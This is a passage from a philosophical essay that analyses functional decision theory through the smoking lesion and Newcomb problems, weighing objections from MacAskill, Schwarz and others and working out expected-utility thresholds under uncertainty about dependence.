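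The Scottish case also helps explain why the lesion problem is different. FDT's output affects medical statistics too, because smoking would no longer be a sign of cancer if carriers of the lesion didn't smoke. But the predictor fills the boxes based on how people in her sample chose, whereas a tumour develops the same way whatever carriers choose.

### From categories to simulations

Neal divides predictors by how they work, and his realistic ones categorize people by facts such as birthplace, height and brain volume. In one of his examples, 80% of people are in a group where 5% take one box, and the other 20% are in a group where 55% do. A predictor who knows only these figures and each person's group can reach 77% accuracy for both one-boxers and two-boxers if she makes some of her predictions at random. That is far above the 50.05% at which simple evidential decision theory (EDT) starts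 to favour taking one box.

Neal thinks everyone should take both boxes from such a predictor, for the same reason the smoker should smoke. The choice and the prediction have common causes, and the choice doesn't affect the prediction. He imagines a town of Norwegian and Italian families where the predictor is right 80% of the time, perhaps by using church membership lists, library records or bowling scores. A causal agent doesn't need to know which, because taking both boxes is better in every case.

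An FDT agent may need to find out what depends on her decision. A prediction based on her bowling score doesn't depend on what her decision function returns, but one based on how her neighbours chose might, if they follow FDT too. A commenter on Schwarz's essay made the general point that a causal agent can treat the predictor as a black box, while an FDT agent has to know how it works. This is a disadvantage of FDT, since people seldom know how others predict them.

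The dependence is much clearer when the predictor simulates the agent's thoughts in detail. Neal assumes that the agent has a 50% chance of being the simulation and that, if she is, she still cares about the real person's winnings. Taking one box costs her $1,000 if she is real and earns the real person $1,000,000 if she is simulated. A causal agent therefore values taking one box at $499,500 more than taking both, so she takes one. An FDT agent also takes one box, but she doesn't need to consider whether she is real, because the simulation computes her decision function.

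The two approaches lead to different choices if the simulation has no experiences. Neal would then treat the simulation like prediction by category, so a causal agent who knew that she was conscious would take both boxes. An FDT agent would take one box, because an unconscious simulation still computes the decision function.

There may be no sharp line between predicting from categories and predicting by simulation. Neal describes a predictor who uses more and more attributes, perhaps down to the strengths of individual synapses. The predictor would have to know how the brain works to use so much detail well, and would seemingly have to simulate the brain to be very accurate.

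MacAskill bases another objection on this kind of gradual change, imagining a physical process like the lesion that becomes more and more like a predictor. At some point FDT has to switch from recommending both boxes to recommending one, and he finds it very implausible that a tiny physical change could make that difference. He also considers a person who looks at the process to decide whether to fill the box. Since someone is now making predictions, he expects FDT's defenders to recommend one box.

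A commenter disagreed, saying that the process still didn't depend on the decision in the simplest graph they could draw, and asked whether MacAskill was drawing a different one. He may have been. His description allows both graphs, just as the two doctors' patient records fit either doctor. Choosing between the graphs requires knowing whether the person filling the box had reasoned about what the agent would decide.

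The switch itself is a weaker objection, because under any theory that has agents choose the act with the highest value, there is some point at which a small change in the facts reverses the choice. An agent following causal decision theory who slowly became more confident that smoking causes cancer would eventually quit too.

### A lesion that is never wrong

A post on an online forum describes versions of the smoking lesion problem and Newcomb's problem that leave nothing to chance. Everyone with the lesion smokes and gets cancer, everyone without it does neither, and the predictor in Newcomb's problem never errs. The lesion lies outside the "core" of the brain and influences it by releasing hormones. In both problems, everyone who accepts the small gain suffers the big loss, and nobody else does. The post's question is why it then seems natural to let the prediction change with the choice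 while keeping the lesion fixed.

The post gives two reasons for treating the lesion differently from the predictor. First, it is easy to imagine the hormones failing to reach the brain, but hard to imagine a brain settling on one act while its owner does another. Second, people describe the two problems differently. Readers accept a lesion that stopped affecting behaviour as the same lesion because it would still cause cancer, but they would feel that the problem had changed if it involved a predictor who no longer predicted, as the description requires. The post concludes that these hypotheticals depend partly on physics and partly on linguistic convention.

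If that is right, then whoever describes the case partly decides whether cancer depends on the smoker's decision. But a perfect correlation doesn't create dependence by itself. In Yudkowsky and Soares's formal model, FDT's own outputs already match smoking perfectly to the lesion, so the match doesn't have to hold in a hypothetical where the outputs are different. Raising the cancer rate among carriers from 99% to 100%, and lowering it among other people from 1% to 0%, doesn't change the advantage of smoking.

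The case would be different if the match had to hold whatever the agent decided, because something would have to enforce it. If the hormones override every decision that doesn't fit, her output makes no difference and FDT has no preference. If someone gives the lesion only to people who would decide to smoke, as the maker in Coin Flip Creation might, her output may matter a great deal. She can't tell from the perfect correlation which of these is true.

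Whether the lesion is in the core of the brain matters less, because the agent's decision wouldn't affect whether she had it either way.

Some of the case's appeal may come from ordinary language. Schwarz, crediting Terry Horgan, notes that when a predictor is highly reliable, people can hear "if you took one box, you would get a million" as true, because they reason backwards from the choice to the prediction. Someone might likewise hear "if she refrained, she wouldn't have the lesion" as true. That would be a sound inference about a stranger, but an FDT agent needs to know what would change if her output changed.

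### How sure does she have to be?

So far the smoker has either had the arrow in her graph or not. She might instead be unsure. Let w be her probability that cancer tracks her output with 99% accuracy, so that she has a 99% chance of cancer if FDT returns "smoke" and a 1% chance if it returns "refrain". With probability 1 − w, her chance of cancer is some fixed number c whatever FDT returns. Her output is certain to control her act. Then

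EU(smoke) = w × $10,000 + (1 − w)(1 − c) × $1,000,000 + $1,000

EU(refrain) = w × $990,000 + (1 − w)(1 − c) × $1,000,000

The terms containing c cancel, and refraining comes out ahead by

$980,000 × w − $1,000

She should therefore refrain if w is greater than 1/980, or about 0.1%. If w is 1%, refraining is better by $8,800. If w is 0.05%, smoking is better by $510.

The threshold rises if the possible link is less accurate:

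| Accuracy with which cancer might track her output | She refrains if w is above |
|---|---|
| 99% | 0.10% |
| 90% | 0.125% |
| 75% | 0.2% |
| 60% | 0.5% |
| 51% | 5% |

The evidential agent's threshold was also 1/980, but it applied to the correlation between smoking and the lesion. An FDT agent can ignore that correlation only if she is at least 99.9% sure that she is right to ignore it.

For an ordinary disease, that should be easy if her doubts are only about the facts. The chance that somebody is secretly giving people tumours based on forecasts of their smoking is surely far below one in a thousand. But she might also have philosophical doubts. She could know exactly how the lesion works and still give 1% probability to the view that a lesion which reliably accompanies a decision depends on it. If she put that 1% into the formula, she would refrain from smoking.

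I think she should keep this second kind of doubt out, because it isn't about anything that could happen to her. The same people have the lesion and the same people die whichever philosophical view is correct. But a two-boxer can say something similar about money that is already in the boxes, so a defender of FDT who relies on this answer must explain why it doesn't apply there too.

### Is causal decision theory any better off?

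Yudkowsky and Soares point out that causal decision theory (CDT) also needs a graph. CDT is just as sensitive to mistakes in this case. By the same calculation, a causal agent should refrain from smoking if she thinks there is more than a 1/980 chance that smoking raises her risk of cancer from 1% to 99%.

But researchers can test whether smoking causes cancer with a randomised trial like the one in Neal's smoking story. That trial doesn't test the dependence FDT relies on, between cancer and the output of a person's decision function, because it changes what people do without changing what their decision functions return. If researchers made people take one box or two after the predictor had filled the boxes, they would also find no effect on the contents, so the trial can't distinguish a predictor from a lesion.

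An indirect test might do better. Researchers could teach different decision rules to randomly chosen people before the predictor examined them, then check whether the contents of the boxes varied with the rule. In the lesion problem, cancer wouldn't vary with the rule. The test wouldn't make FDT itself output anything new, but it would be good evidence about which things vary with people's reasoning. Nobody has yet shown how to get from such evidence to a complete graph.

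Schwarz also rejects Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that CDT agents, like FDT agents, imagine something impossible because they change the act while keeping the decision function's output fixed. He answers that supposing an agent took one box means supposing that her decision function returned "one box", which is not impossible. He adds that many detailed versions of CDT don't rely on Pearl's graphs. If he is right, causal theorists mainly need evidence about what causes what, while FDT's defenders still have to explain what their hypotheticals mean.

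A better reply is that the smoking lesion problem specifies its biology. The agent knows that the lesion causes the cancer, and Yudkowsky and Soares observe that the cancer isn't evaluating her future decisions. If an account of subjunctive dependence let an inherited lesion vary with her output, even though nobody had predicted her choice, it would be hard to distinguish from EDT. She therefore has much better grounds for leaving out the arrow than she would with most of MacAskill's predictors. But the case then shows only what FDT recommends once someone has drawn the graph.

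FDT might still recommend smoking without a graph. Yudkowsky and Soares mention that some functional decision theorists hope to use conditional probabilities instead, so that an agent would condition on the statement that her function returns a certain act. Nobody has defined such probabilities for mathematical statements that are false. If someone did, the smoker would probably still smoke. FDT returns the same act for a given set of beliefs and desires whether or not she has the lesion, so conditioning on its output should not change her beliefs about her health.

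Dependence may also come in degrees. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a predictor's errors weaken the link between prediction and choice without eliminating it. The smoker could then refrain from smoking if a change in her output would change her chance of cancer by more than a tenth of a percentage point. On this approach, the value of each act would change smoothly as one of MacAskill's processes became more like a predictor.

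Sometimes she can calculate the degree. Suppose the predictor fills each Scot's opaque box at random, with a probability equal to the share of Scots in the sample who took one box. If FDT agents make up 2% of Scots and of the sample, changing their output changes that probability by two percentage points. Taking one box is then worth $19,000 more to them than taking both. For an inherited lesion, the degree is presumably zero. There is no agreed way to estimate the degree for a stranger whose method nobody knows, and an error of a tenth of a percentage point could reverse the choice.

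In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues that FDT is too underspecified to give real recommendations, and that the ones it supposedly gives are extremely implausible. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a reply by a published decision theorist, accepts that FDT may be under-defined and sketches a "pragmatic" version meant to avoid MacAskill's and Schwarz's objections. The complaint about underspecification is too strong for the smoking lesion, because the only dependence that matters there is whether cancer depends on the agent's decision, and the description of the problem settles that. The complaint has more force against FDT's advice to take one box from a predictor when the agent knows only how often the predictor has been right.
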